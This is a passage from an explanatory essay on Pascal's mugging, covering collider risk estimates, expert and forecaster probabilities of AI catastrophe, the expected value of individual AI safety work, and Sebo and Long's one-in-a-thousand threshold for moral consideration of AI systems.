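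The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the collider's risk assessments in 2000. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he recalls colleagues resisting the elementary point that one must consider how bad a disaster would be as well as how unlikely it is. If one can show only that the probability of destroying the Earth is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, the expected loss could be as high as about 100,000 lives. If future people count too, Kent puts the limit very roughly at 10¹³ lives. Because these are upper limits, they show that the safety argument was too weak, not that anyone should have expected so many deaths.

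Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several arguments to rule out danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes should quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues thought this approach was much better than a single calculation, but they still wanted more work on the chance of error before the collider started.

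According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Even if the combined arguments have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of disaster if they do fail would have to be below 10⁻³⁴ for the overall probability to be that low. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of what would happen if accepted physics were wrong.

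### Does the formula help the mugger?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but the risks of dropping it and not dropping it balance, as do the risks of typing and not typing QWERTYUIOP. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the overall estimate should still be about one in ten million.

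A mugger could use the formula too. If his victim has calculated a 10⁻³⁰ chance that he has magic powers, he can ask how sure she is of her method. She should admit that it could be wrong, and her overall credence may well be higher than 10⁻³⁰. But the mugger still has to give her a reason to think his story is likely if her method fails.

### Kent on speculative physics

Kent also considers Pascal's mugging in relation to his own research. He thinks physicists may discover laws beyond quantum theory that make much more powerful computers possible. If so, he would prefer humans to find them while they can still influence how AI develops, before AI systems begin designing themselves. If the probability p of such a discovery is small but its impact I is enormous, the product p × I could still be high enough to justify a large research programme.

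He recognises that many speculative projects could make the same claim. Before trusting such a product, he wants a lower limit for p, an upper limit for I, and a search for other hypotheses with a product at least as large. A mugger's victim rarely makes this search, but it is useful because some other improbable use of the money may look better even if her calculation favours paying.

Kent puts his own credence in measurements that go beyond quantum theory at 0.1, and his credence that they lead to much more powerful computing in the medium term at 0.01. He notes that even credences 1,000 times smaller would leave p × I very large, unless an answer to Pascal's mugging requires a severe reduction in the impact. A thousandth of 0.01 is one in 100,000, about the chance of an engine failure on a flight, so the physics isn't improbable enough to make this a mugging. But a funder also needs to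 know how likely the money is to bring about the discovery in time, and whether an earlier discovery by humans would make AI safer. Kent raises questions like these and says he has no definitive answers.

### Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

People who call concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging often assume that the probability of catastrophe is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS News that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of taking over from humans. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who had worked on Karnofsky's adjustment and by then ran the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

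Some estimates are much lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave a median of 3%. But even 0.38% is 3,800 times one in a million.

All these figures could be badly wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate a probability, so they have to rely on judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for an event like this. A survey's wording can also inflate estimates of small probabilities.

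*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the situation to that of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed estimates from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero just because nobody can measure it yet, but it doesn't show that 10% is a better estimate than 0.1%.

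A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes a debate in which one person claims that a disaster has a 1% chance. A minute of argument reduces her estimate to 0.1%, another minute reduces it to 0.01%, and her opponent has five more arguments of similar quality. She should estimate where the number would settle if they had time to finish, instead of multiplying 0.01% by the stakes.

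### What one person's effort can change

As Thornley's asteroid example showed, even when a catastrophe is likely, any one person may have only a small chance of preventing it. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together reduce the probability of extinction by one percentage point. If they contribute equally, each reduces it by one in a million, about the chance of casting the deciding vote in a close election with 10 million voters. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, each worker saves 8,000 lives in expectation, or eight if the group achieves only a thousandth as much.

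These probabilities are small, but a single aircraft inspector also makes only a small difference to the chance of an accident, and nobody considers careful inspection a case of Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that safety engineers deliberately avoid systems that depend on one person's heroism, so good work usually makes an already unlikely accident slightly less likely.

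The comparison is weaker in one respect, because airlines have records of millions of flights, while estimates of AI safety research's effect are mostly guesswork. Another commenter imagines multiplying five factors, each of which could be off by a factor of ten. If all five are off in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 100,000. The research might also increase the risk, for example by helping companies build more capable systems. A person who can't tell whether her work would help or harm faces something like Greaves's complex cluelessness, whatever the size of the risk.

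The Pascal's mugging objection is stronger against arguments that depend on an astronomical number of future lives. Someone might accept a 10⁻²⁰ chance of making a difference because 10⁴⁰ people could exist, which gives an expected 10²⁰ lives. A high risk of extinction doesn't answer the objection, because such an enormous future is less likely if humanity will probably die out soon. The calculation must include the probability of that future as well as the probability that the person's work makes a difference.

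### A one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness

In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They count a chance of one in a thousand as non-negligible, and think some AI systems will reach it by 2030. They consider features that consciousness might require, such as a biological body, and estimate how likely each is to be necessary and how likely AI systems are to lack it. They argue that even quite sceptical estimates leave a chance above one in a thousand.

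Their proposal is fairly modest, because its threshold is 1,000 times as high as the FDA's one in a million and it requires only that people take a system's interests into account, not that they treat it as an equal. But the probability that a system is conscious is much harder to estimate than the risk from a food additive, because scientists disagree about what consciousness is and have no accepted test for it in a machine. The estimate also depends on which features are on the list, since adding another possible requirement lowers the probability. If the requirements tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent gives the wrong answer.

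The threshold also creates a sharp jump. Suppose a company runs a trillion copies of a system with a 0.09% chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious copies is 900 million, but the threshold alone doesn't require people to consider any of them. A single copy of a system with a 0.11% chance would qualify for consideration. Removing the threshold avoids this result, but then every system with any chance of consciousness counts, and a company could make its machines' interests outweigh everyone else's by running enough copies.
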